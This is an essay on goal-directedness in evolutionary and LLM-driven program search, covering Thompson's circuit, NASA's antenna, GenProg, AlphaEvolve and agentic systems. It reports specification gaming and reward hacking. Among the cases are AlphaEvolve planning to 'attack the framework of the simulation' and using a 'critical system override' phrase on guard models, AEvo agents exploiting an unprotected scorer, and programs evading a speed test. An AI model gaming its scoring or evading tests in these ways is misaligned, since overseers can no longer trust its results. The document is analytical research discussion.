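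Copying is a special case, because a program that copies itself becomes more common without any added reward. A program that computes x² gains nothing from doing so unless someone arranges a benefit. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave each of 32 regions of a soup its own polynomial to compute. Passing a test on its region's polynomial raised a program's chance of interacting with another program from 30% to as much as 100%. Passing didn't copy the program, so programs still had to evolve a way to copy themselves.

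Random bytes evolved into programs that could copy themselves and compute polynomials. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes of their memory for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. The number rose again when smaller copiers replaced them and left room for arithmetic.

No region solved polynomials above the first degree without contact with other regions. When 5% of partners came from the whole soup, solutions to easy tasks could spread to regions with harder tasks and serve as starting points there. Cicala and colleagues also gave single tasks the whole population of 524,288 programs, 32 times the size of one region. Those runs solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, even when programs got credit for nearly correct answers. As in Avida, rewards for other tasks helped more than a better reward for the target task.

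Evolving the copying mechanism didn't help with the tasks, though. The system solved more of the harder polynomials when the researchers built copying into it.

### Is novelty search just random search?

Novelty search can't aim at new behavior directly, so it varies its candidates blindly and measures what they do. As the archive fills, selection spreads the candidates more evenly over the possible behaviors. One objection is that this amounts to picking behaviors at random, and that random search needs no special algorithm.

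But picking behaviors at random is very different from picking programs at random. Many programs produce the same behavior, and a random one will often leave the robot turning in circles or stuck against a wall. If a maze has 500 squares and a method made the robot equally likely to end on any of them, it would reach the goal about once in 500 tries. Random programs could take far longer, because so few of them move the robot far from its start. Lehman and Stanley's control, which varied programs but chose parents at random, did worse than novelty search for much the same reason.

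Other direct comparisons mostly agree. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) studied networks in which training adjusts only the output connections. With the same number of trials, novelty search covered a wider range of behaviors than random sampling, and covered it more evenly, at every network size. In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023), the result depended on how behavior was described. Novelty search found 18% to 32% more kinds of swarm behavior than random sampling when people had designed the description, but random sampling always did better when the description came from an image-recognition network that had never been trained on swarms.

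The objection is stronger when the range of behaviors is enormous. Ten features with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, far too many for a search to cover evenly. Lehman and Stanley reply that novelty search still solved mazes when they described behavior with 400 numbers. But those numbers recorded the robot's path, and most combinations were impossible because a robot can't jump across the maze from one moment to the next. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search gets lost in less restricted problems. In their experiments, a person picked promising candidates and novelty search explored from there. This combination solved the deceptive mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone.

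### Does the goal come in by another door?

Somebody has to choose how to describe behavior. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) says that people design the description by hand, using prior knowledge of the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that this makes the results depend on the practitioner's beliefs. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure must suit the problem. If they had described robots by their average speed, novelty search would have done little to reward exploring the maze.

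Describing robots by their final position builds knowledge about the task into the search, as a well-chosen instruction set does. This knowledge includes the fact that places matter, but not which place is the goal. If the experimenter moves the goal to another corner and the robots can't detect the goal, they will finish in the same places as before, with the same novelty, so the same programs will become parents. By the test of changing the goal, this part of the search contains no goal representation.

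Lehman and Stanley's robots could detect the goal's direction, even though nothing rewarded them for using that information. Moving the goal would change where the robots went, and so which of them counted as novel. The comparison between methods is still fair, because fitness-based search and the random control used the same sensors.

The experimenter also has to recognize a solution. In the maze experiments, the computer checks whether a robot has reached the goal, and that check does contain a description of the outcome. The check determines when the search stops and which program it returns. But it doesn't affect how the earlier candidates arise or which of them become parents, so the robot would have reached the goal in those 39 runs without it.

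Lehman and Stanley don't count novelty as an objective because, as their field uses the word, an objective describes where the search should go, while novelty depends on where it has already been. One can still call the novelty rule an objective because it steers the search, but it doesn't single out the goal square.

### Splitting the goal instead of dropping it

A more practical challenge is that the search may not need to give up the goal. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) divided the score into many parts and used lexicase selection, which compares candidates on one part at a time in random order.

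One problem Boldi and colleagues tested was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares the knight visits before breaking a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may have to change almost completely to include the last one. They divided the board into blocks and counted the visited squares in each. With 16 or 64 blocks, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites did with the same number of evaluations.

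They also used a deceptive maze, where they added up the robot's progress towards the goal separately for each region. Searches using the undivided score never solved the maze, while every version that divided the score did, and faster than MAP-Elites, which also solved it.

Dividing the maze into regions uses the robot's position, so it brings in much the same knowledge as the cells of MAP-Elites. But dividing the run into periods of time worked about as well, and that needs no map. The experiment had only ten runs per method on two deceptive problems and no direct comparison with novelty search, so it doesn't establish which approach is better in general. But it shows that a search can get past deception while every part of its score still measures progress towards the goal. In these cases, the trouble was that adding the parts of the score into one number hid what the poorer candidates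 did well.

Splitting the score helps only if some of its parts distinguish between poor candidates. If every candidate gets zero on every part, lexicase selection chooses at random. Novelty search can still distinguish those candidates by what they do.

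## What do solutions look like when only the score carries the goal?

Most people who use evolutionary search reward the goal, but a requirement they forget to put in the fitness function has no influence on the run. Sometimes this does no harm. In other runs, the winning solution has an excellent score but is useless, or it works in a way that nobody would have thought to specify.

### A circuit that distinguishes two tones

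Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with components that software can rearrange. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells. Each cell can compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbors, and 1,800 bits specify the whole corner.

The input was a square wave that repeated either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second. The output had to be a steady 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster wave takes 0.1 milliseconds to repeat, more than 20,000 times as long.

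The computer tested each candidate on the real chip:

1. Load the candidate's 1,800 bits onto the chip.
2. Play ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency.
3. Add up the output voltage over each tone to get a reading.
4. Compute the score, (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|.

The score is high when the average output differs a lot between the two tones. It uses the absolute value of that difference, so either tone can give the higher voltage, and the best circuits switched from one arrangement to the other during the run.

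Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, both close to 1/30,600, so that circuits that just passed the input straight to the output would score zero. When he had earlier set both constants to 1, small measurement effects gave these circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those experiments failed, and he stresses that the score has to register very small improvements.

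The population had 50 candidates. In the first generation, the best produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. After 650, its output stayed high for most of the slower tone. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

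Thompson then looked for cells that he could hold at a constant value without affecting the output. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

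A logic gate is a small group of transistors that behaves like logic only if the designer gives it time to settle at 0 or 1. The score didn't reward settling, and the evolved circuit used the transistors' continuous behavior instead. Later probing showed that the circuit is inactive while its input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, it responds correctly to how long the input was high. One guess is that a slow change in electric charge somewhere on the chip explains this. The circuit didn't work in simulation or when rebuilt from separate small chips.

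The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. The chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31 °C during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 43 °C and at 23.5 °C, the output for one of the tones occasionally flipped to the wrong voltage for a moment. When Thompson loaded the best candidate onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also did worse on another chip of the same model. Evolution could repair these partial failures. In the new corner, another member of the population was already within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

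An engineer designing a product would normally require its circuit to work on any chip of the same model. Thompson's score did not include this requirement, because he ran every test on one corner of one chip. He had deliberately let evolution use the chip's physics, so the result was a success for his purposes. To get a more dependable circuit, he proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. The score would then depend partly on how well a circuit tolerated these differences, although he warned that no set of tests could cover every combination of conditions.

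### An antenna that met its mission's needs

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) needed antennas for three small satellites. Hornby, Globus and colleagues explain that designing antennas by hand takes a lot of time and expertise, which made evolutionary search attractive.

Each antenna had to transmit at one microwave frequency and receive at another, while reflecting little power back to the transmitter. It also had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimeters wide and tall. At first, the signal had to be strong enough in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis. A simulator calculated how each bent wire would radiate, and the fitness functions penalized wires that reflected too much power or whose signal was too weak in a required direction.

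*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) presented an early design and a flight prototype. According to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team used two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings and fitness functions, and built the best antenna from each.

The mission's requirements changed while those antennas were going through flight tests. A new orbit required the signal to also cover directions closer to the axis. The team made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the fitness functions, and ran them again. Tech Briefs reports that within a month the team had designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. NASA approved one of the new designs and installed it on the satellites, which launched on March 22, 2006. These antennas were the first computer-evolved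 hardware in space.

The second round came close to testing what happens when only the goal changes. The team edited the description of the desired outcome, kept most of the rest the same, and got different antennas.

The antennas looked like badly bent paperclips, and no engineer would have drawn them. This didn't matter, because the mission needed a good signal from a small, light object, not a tidy shape. The score measured nearly what the engineers wanted. They also tested real antennas before launch, so they could catch simulator errors that the score wouldn't have revealed.

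### Perfect scores for broken programs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Several involve GenProg, a genetic programming system that repairs faulty software. The user supplies a set of tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes.

In one case, the faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers but sometimes failed. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A test that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out. A human programmer wouldn't need that test, because they already know that sorting a list shouldn't delete its contents.

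In another GenProg experiment, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with a correct answer stored in a file. Several generations into the run, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program gave full marks when the files were missing. The other candidates got full marks too, so the deletion gave the one responsible no advantage. Selection can explain why a program that returns empty lists spreads, but the deletion needed only one program that happened to contain the wrong command.

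Robert Feldt had a similar problem in 1997 when he evolved software for stopping aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controlled the brakes on a cable that catches the aircraft, and it was supposed to avoid putting too much stress on the plane or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the simulator couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero like a car's mileage counter. The simulator then recorded no stress.

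Charles Ofria was studying programs that copied themselves, and he wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise.

Programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. Ofria replaced these with random inputs like those in the main environment, but programs then evolved to perform speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

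Selection can explain this result without assuming that the programs intended to hide their speed from Ofria. Mutations produced many kinds of fast program, and the test deleted those that were fast during the test but let through those that were fast only elsewhere.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, looking for surprising ones. The collection therefore shows that such failures occur in many kinds of task, but not how often. The researchers think the most common source of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what people meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

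### Loopholes in mathematical scoring

The problem persists in newer systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model writes new candidates, on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, but the paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon".

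It affected the first problem they tried, which was to find how large a certain ratio of integrals can get across all choices of function. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and every attempt eventually produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

As a simpler example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If a function equals 1 at those eleven points and 0 everywhere else, the area under it is 0, but the program's estimate will be 1. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with limited heights and fixed step widths, which leave less room for such errors.

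For other problems, the researchers closed loopholes in advance. One search was for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Moving some corners very close together can make their distances from another corner almost equal without solving the problem. They therefore divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowded corners made the score worse.

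A tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows what can happen when the score omits part of the goal. The task is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The researchers prompted the language model to find a method that worked for every n, but they scored programs only on perfect squares, such as 16, 25 and 36, so a program lost no points for failing on other values. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but the one that the researchers examined gave inconsistent results on other values of n.

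In one experiment, the score favored a program that bypassed a logic puzzle over one that solved it. The evolved programs asked yes-or-no questions of three guards, some of whom might lie, and then chose one of three doors. The best prize was $110, and cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules, but it averaged only $83 because the models made mistakes on its complicated questions. Later programs raised the average, and the one that finally reached $110 did so by telling the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth.

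AlphaEvolve's language model wrote that it would "attack the framework of the simulation itself" before it produced the manipulative questions, whereas GenProg's mutations involved no such plan. A high score for the wrong thing can therefore come from blind variation or from a system that describes the loophole first, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Other researchers have run into loopholes with the same kind of system. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that measures progress through a step-by-step procedure in geometry. Some early candidates relied on clues about how many steps had been taken, such as a running count of objects the procedure had created. Such a count changes as the procedure runs, whether or not the geometry gets simpler. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a related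 system, says that users must design an "unhackable" scoring program by hand. This is hard to guarantee because the designer has to anticipate candidates that don't exist yet.

### A different goal or no goal

Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to a genie that grants a wish literally, in a way the wisher didn't expect. The comparison fits the results but not the process, because a genie in a story can understand what the wisher meant and choose to ignore it. In the sorting example, the tests were GenProg's only description of a properly sorted list, so the program contained no representation of what its users meant beyond them.

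Suppose Thompson had wanted a circuit that only had to work in one corner of one chip, at a steady temperature. With the same score and the same random numbers, the run would have produced the same circuit, but nobody would count its sensitivity to temperature as a fault. What he wanted could affect the run only through the choices he made in setting it up, such as the score and the encoding. After that, selection depended only on the score.

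One could say that each search had the goal of getting a high score, which the experimenter had given it by accident in place of the intended goal. One could also say that the search had no goal, and that some candidates left more copies than others because of how the scoring program worked. Both descriptions fit the empty lists and the overflowing brake force equally well. Choosing between them depends on what counts as a goal, and more examples of loopholes in blind searches wouldn't settle that.

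## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

GenProg could delete its users' answer files because its mutations contained no information about what the users wanted. A language model can read a description of the task before it writes any code.

A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text and code to continue the text it receives. If that text contains a program and a request to improve it, the continuation is usually another program. A language model can therefore replace mutation and crossover, leaving the rest of the evolutionary search mostly unchanged.

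### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores what the model writes. One of its tasks was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each has to go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A candidate program gives a number to every bin with room for the item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest number. The usual rule, Best Fit, picks the bin with the least room left.

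The search works like this:

1. Keep a database of programs, divided into separate groups.
2. Pick some high-scoring programs from one group.
3. Put them into a prompt, which is the text that the model will continue.
4. Take the new program that the model writes, run it on test problems and compute its score.
5. If the program works, add it to the database with its score. Go back to step 2.

According to *Materials science in the era of large language models*, FunSearch gives the model a specification of the problem and the best programs so far, and prompts it to combine aspects of them. This is much like crossover, except that the model can use the problem specification when it combines the programs.

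The gain on bin packing was modest. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested FunSearch's rule on 20 standard problems. The rule used 5.3% more bins than a mathematical lower bound, while Best Fit used 5.8% more.

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, gives the model a fuller account of the task. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the goal in ordinary language, and AlphaEvolve adds this description to the prompt. The user also supplies a first program, usually a naive one, and the scoring program. In the loop described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from its database, the model proposes a change to the code, and the scoring program runs the result. Only correct programs that rank near the top go into the database, which can use a grid like the one in MAP-Elites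 to keep different kinds of program.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49.

A written goal still leaves the user with a lot of work. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often didn't know what they had left out until they saw the first results.

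### Is the variation still blind?

By the test of changing the goal, a language model's variation isn't blind. Suppose the prompt asks for a rule that uses as few bins as possible, and someone changes it to ask for a rule that fills all the bins evenly. With the same parents and random numbers, crossover would produce the same offspring as before. The language model would probably write a different program, even before anything has been scored, because its prompt has changed.

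The description can also save the search a lot of trial and error. If it specifies that no item is smaller than 20 units, the model can infer that a gap of 15 units will stay empty. A blind search can discover this only if programs that avoid such gaps happen to appear and win their tournaments.

A model given a description of the problem may not use it much. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believed that the model in FunSearch made little use of the problem's context, and saw it mainly as a source of varied, well-formed programs with an occasional interesting idea. If they are right, FunSearch is closer to a blind search than one would expect from its prompt, and it relies heavily on selection to find out which ideas are good.

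Systems also differ in the feedback they give the model on earlier attempts. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (Yu, Yang and Fan, 2026) compares several systems that evolve rules for scheduling and similar problems. In Evolution of Heuristics, the prompt contains no feedback, not even a score. LLM-LNS adds the score, and ReEvo adds written comments on what went well or badly. Yu and colleagues regard most such systems as still random evolutionary searches, because the model gets little information about why a program failed.

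In one system, a language model writes small functions that measure features of the solutions a program produces, looking for features that separate good solutions from bad ones. The model that writes the next program then receives a comparison of the parent programs on those features. This comparison indicates some of what went wrong, but not which change will work.

A model can have detailed information about the goal but little about its past attempts, as in Evolution of Heuristics. Deleting the goal from the prompt wouldn't necessarily make the variation blind. A parent program with variables called "item" and "remaining capacity" reveals the task, and the model's training data probably included many packing programs. To measure what the goal description contributes, an experimenter would have to remove it, disguise the parent programs and keep everything else the same. The recent experiments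 on more independent systems keep the description and vary other things.

### From a fixed loop to an agent

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure decides which parents the model sees and when it writes. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, express this kind of variation as

Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P))

where P is the collection of programs and scores, Sample is the rule for picking parents, and Generate is the language model. They replace it with

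Vary(P) = Agent(P, K, f)

where K is a library of reference material and f is the scoring function. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and can use tools, for example to read files or run code. This one chooses which earlier programs to study, tests its changes and revises them as often as it likes before it submits a new version.

Peng and colleagues traced what such an agent did on the bin-packing task. Their system, AgenticEvolve, keeps the database and its separate groups but puts an agent in charge of each group. The agent can't see the test problems used for scoring, but the task description includes how they were made. Each problem has 120 items of 20 to 100 units, and each bin holds 150 units.

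The agent started with Best Fit and generated its own 400 sequences of items. It found that bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the wasted space. It then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given how much room it had now. Bins with less than 20 units left would waste all of it. For bins with more room, the estimate was mostly between 7 and 11 units.

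Suppose the estimated waste is 9 units for every bin with at least 20 units left, and an item of 40 units arrives. One bin has 55 units left and another has 90. Best Fit chooses the first, which leaves a useless gap of 15 units and raises that bin's expected waste from 9 to 15. The agent's rule chooses the second, which then has 50 units left and still has an expected waste of 9.

The agent adjusted the estimates on its own sequences and checked that the rule beat Best Fit before submitting it. This first submission reduced the excess over the lower bound on the hidden test problems from 6.55% to 5.39%.

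Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, let an agent change the search procedure itself. After each stretch of search, the agent in their system, AEvo, reads the record and edits the procedure for the next stretch. In one run, the search began by always rewriting the best program so far. When that stalled, the agent changed the procedure to generate several alternatives and score them locally. Later it fixed a fault that had kept feedback from reaching the model, and removed outdated feedback. Its last two changes made the results worse.

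### What the agents gained, and at what cost

The comparisons use different tasks and different kinds of budget. OpenEvolve, which appears in all three papers, is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. K-Search is another evolutionary system driven by a language model.

| System | Task | With the agent | Fixed loop | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | Bin packing (excess bins, new problems) | 2.9% to 4.1% | 5.0% to 5.5% (OpenEvolve) | 90 new programs for the agent, up to 180 for the loop |
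| AVO | Three programs for graphics chips | 22% to 39% better | K-Search | 11.2 hours per task |
| AEvo | Terminal-Bench (computer tasks by text command) | 53.8 | 44.3 (best of five) | 20 rounds |
| AEvo | ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 47.0 | 36.0 (best of five) | 20 rounds |
| AEvo | Speeding up code for a simulated processor | 1,138 cycles | 2,464 cycles (OpenEvolve, same model) | 100 rounds |

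The agents won every comparison in the table, but methods that run for the same number of rounds can spend different amounts. On the two benchmarks, AEvo cost about three times as much per round as the fixed loops, and its average gain over the best of them was 26%. On the processor task it cost $1.23 per round, compared with $0.57 for OpenEvolve. Chen and colleagues matched running time, which doesn't measure how much each method spent on its language model.

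Peng and colleagues give the clearest account of cost. They ran each method five times with each of three inexpensive models. At equal cost, AgenticEvolve did better than OpenEvolve with two of the models and about equally well with the third. AgenticEvolve resends the agent's long conversation at every step, which is expensive. But under OpenEvolve, one model sometimes wrote enormous amounts of reasoning because it couldn't run the code to check the result, and with that model AgenticEvolve was cheaper.

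AVO's longest run lasted seven days. The agent worked on attention, a central calculation in language models that engineers had already spent months optimizing for NVIDIA's chips. It tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. The best version ran up to 3.5% faster than the library from NVIDIA, where the AVO researchers work, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source program. In some settings, the differences were within measurement error.

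Chen and colleagues then asked the agent to adapt the program to a related form of attention. It did so in about 30 minutes without further guidance, and the new version beat one competitor by up to 7.0% and the other by up to 9.3%.

### Which parts made the difference?

An agent differs from a fixed loop in several ways. Peng and colleagues isolated one by removing the agent's ability to run experiments between submissions. The agent kept its long conversation, its access to earlier programs and its freedom to choose among them.

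When the agent could not run experiments, its advantage disappeared. Its excess on the new bin-packing problems rose to between 5.1% and 5.6%, and it did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve with any model, either on bin packing or on the second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop. Being able to choose its next step apparently helped the agent little unless it could also run experiments.

Peng and colleagues cite two similar results from other teams. SR-Scientist, an agent that looks for equations, closely fitted 63.6% of problems with one language model, but only 35.7% after its data-analysis tool was removed. The drop was smaller with two other models. Another agent, ReASearch, lost a third of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 when it couldn't run code.

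Chen and colleagues removed two other parts of AVO and gave each version 24 hours per task. The table shows how long the resulting programs took to run, in microseconds.

| Version | Attention task | Mixture-of-experts task |
|---|---|---|
| Full AVO | 18.4 | 327 |
| Without the library | 18.8 | 374 |
| Without the check for stagnation | 34.6 | 484 |

The library of programming guides, chip specifications and existing code mattered less than one might expect, probably because the model had already learned much of this in training. The check for stagnation detects when the agent is stuck, reviews the whole run and suggests new directions. Without it, agents could get stuck in a loop, for instance alternating between fast but incorrect programs and correct but slow ones.

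AEvo normally keeps the scoring program out of the agents' reach and controls the record of every candidate itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed these protections, two of three runs on the processor task exploited the scoring and produced no valid result. The third reached 1,167 cycles, almost as good as the full system's result.

### Is it just a matter of asking many times?

A language model gives different answers to the same request, so one could generate thousands of programs and keep the best without using evolution, but the programs may be too similar. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TurboEvolve*, note that separate requests with similar prompts can return near-duplicates, because the model answers each one without access to its other answers. Their system prompts the model for several distinct programs in one reply, and increases the number when the search stalls.

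Chen and colleagues ran a related experiment that repeated whole agent runs instead of single requests. Eight agents worked separately for 32 hours on each of three tasks. Another eight had the same time but shared their programs every four hours. The sharing group's best program was 4.0% to 12.6% faster than the best from the separate runs. Building on other agents' discoveries therefore produced faster programs than picking the best of eight independent attempts, though Chen and colleagues call the result preliminary.

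More attempts can also be wasteful. Peng and colleagues report that, with a fixed limit on how much text the model could read and write, a system called Vesper did better when it reasoned longer about fewer candidates.

We can't tell from these results how a simple loop like FunSearch's would compare with the same number of independent requests. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the model and the task description the same, but include the original program in every request instead of the best programs so far.

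### Language models against classical genetic programming

Peng and colleagues also compared language models with PySR, a widely used genetic programming system for finding equations. They chose 12 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, each with data generated from a known equation. A method succeeded if its equation predicted values outside the range of the training data to within a strict tolerance.

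| Method | How it varies equations | Problems solved | Cost of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | Mutation and crossover | 1 of 12 | None |
| LLM-SR | Language model in a fixed loop | 3 of 12 | $111.34 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | Agent | 8 of 12 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | Agent that can analyze the data | 8 of 12 | $6.59 |
| AgenticEvolve | Agent that can run experiments | 12 of 12 | $6.54 |

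Using a language model in a fixed loop instead of blind variation solved only two more problems and cost over $100. Each method ran once per problem, so that difference could easily be luck. The difference between PySR and the agents is much too large to be luck.

The tolerance makes PySR look worse than it was. On six of the 12 problems, the mean squared error of its equation was less than a thousandth of the variation in the data, even outside the training range. Those equations would be good enough for many purposes, but only one met the tolerance. Peng and colleagues also ran PySR with settings that the developers of SR-Scientist had published, and tuning it for these problems might have improved its results.

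The only biology problem among the 12 shows how an agent can succeed where other methods struggle. The population's growth rate was P(a + bP + c·sin ωt), where P is the size of the population, t is time, and a, b, c and ω are constants to find. Once ω is known, finding a, b and c is easy. But the standard fitting procedure, which started from a fixed guess, settled on the wrong value of ω and gave very poor predictions even when the form of the equation was right. A search guided only by the score would therefore be likely to discard the right form.

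Two of AgenticEvolve's three agents tried many values of ω in their own experiments, fitted the other constants for each value, and submitted the exact form on their first attempt. The third agent's first submission left ω to the fitting procedure and scored badly. The agent then ran four more experiments, found ω separately, and got the exact form on its second submission. PySR returned a different equation.

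### A theory of directed and undirected evolution

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how much faster evolution could become if its participants directed their own changes. In each generation of their model, the environment is in one of two states. Individuals who choose action a reproduce only in the first state, and those who choose b reproduce only in the second. If the first state occurs with probability p, a family line grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose a. If they all chose a, the line would die out the first time the second state occurred.

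When a fraction f choose a instead, the line loses

R = p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in expected growth per generation, measured on a logarithmic scale. R is zero only when f equals p.

Now p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behavior, and the rest still have the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

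- In Darwinian evolution, behavior never changes within a family line, so the population adapts only as the better line outgrows the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Each generation closes 10% of the gap between its behavior and the best one.
- In agent-directed evolution, individuals first produce one or more variants of their behavior. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then closes 10% of what remains.

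The table shows how many generations the population needs, on average, to cut its loss of growth to 1% of the original amount.

| Type of evolution | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

Lo and Zhao prove that this ranking holds in the long run whenever learning closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the growth lost by keeping the old behavior. In the example, the threshold is 7.8%. If learning closed only 5% of the gap per generation, the Darwinian population would improve faster in the long run than the Lamarckian one.

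The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions account for most of the agents' advantage. With one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the assumption that every variant moves the right way and closes a quarter of the gap on average. Choosing among ten variants saves only another 2.3 generations. Blind variation would send many variants the wrong way, and so would an agent that misunderstood its task.

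The Darwinian population is also much weaker than classical genetic programming because it has no mutation and can only spread a behavior that some member already has. Its 145 generations therefore measure how slowly a rare type takes over, and can't be used to compare blind search with a language model. To make that comparison, Lo and Zhao would need a version in which variants go in random directions and the evaluator keeps the best.

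They also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Search and learning then move behavior towards that target just as fast as they would towards the right one, and more variants speed this up. The population eventually recovers if some of its members still have the right behavior, because those members leave more descendants. Recovery can take a very long time if the two targets are close together.

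### Which part contains the goal?

If classical genetic programming represented the goal anywhere, it was in the fitness function. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve still have a scoring program, but their prompts also include a description of the task. This description represents the desired outcome, and the language model uses it to produce new programs, so the variation step now contains a representation of the goal as well.

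In a fixed loop, this representation has a limited role. The model writes one program per request, and the request ends before the program runs, so the model can't try something else if the program fails. The loop as a whole can try something else if a later prompt contains the failed program and its score, but the sampling rule, not the model, determines which parents go into the prompt.

The agents pass the test more fully. When the first equation failed in the biology problem, the agent kept the same aim and used another method to find ω. The bin-packing agent couldn't see the official test problems, so it made its own from the description and measured wasted space on them. This gave it a second scoring program inside the variation step, which it used to decide which rules to submit. AEvo's agent also judges whether the search procedure is making progress and rewrites it if not.

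These systems therefore contain at least two descriptions of the goal, which can differ. In the tiling problem from the Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was prompted for a method that worked on every grid, but its programs were scored only on perfect squares. Changing the prompt would change which programs the model tends to write. The score affects which programs survive and are chosen as parents, so changing it would also change what the model reads next.

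## Does reliably reaching a target amount to pursuing a goal?

Under some definitions, whether a system has a goal depends only on its behavior. By these definitions, a system is pursuing a target if it keeps reaching it and gets back on course after a disturbance. Other definitions also require the system to store its objective explicitly.

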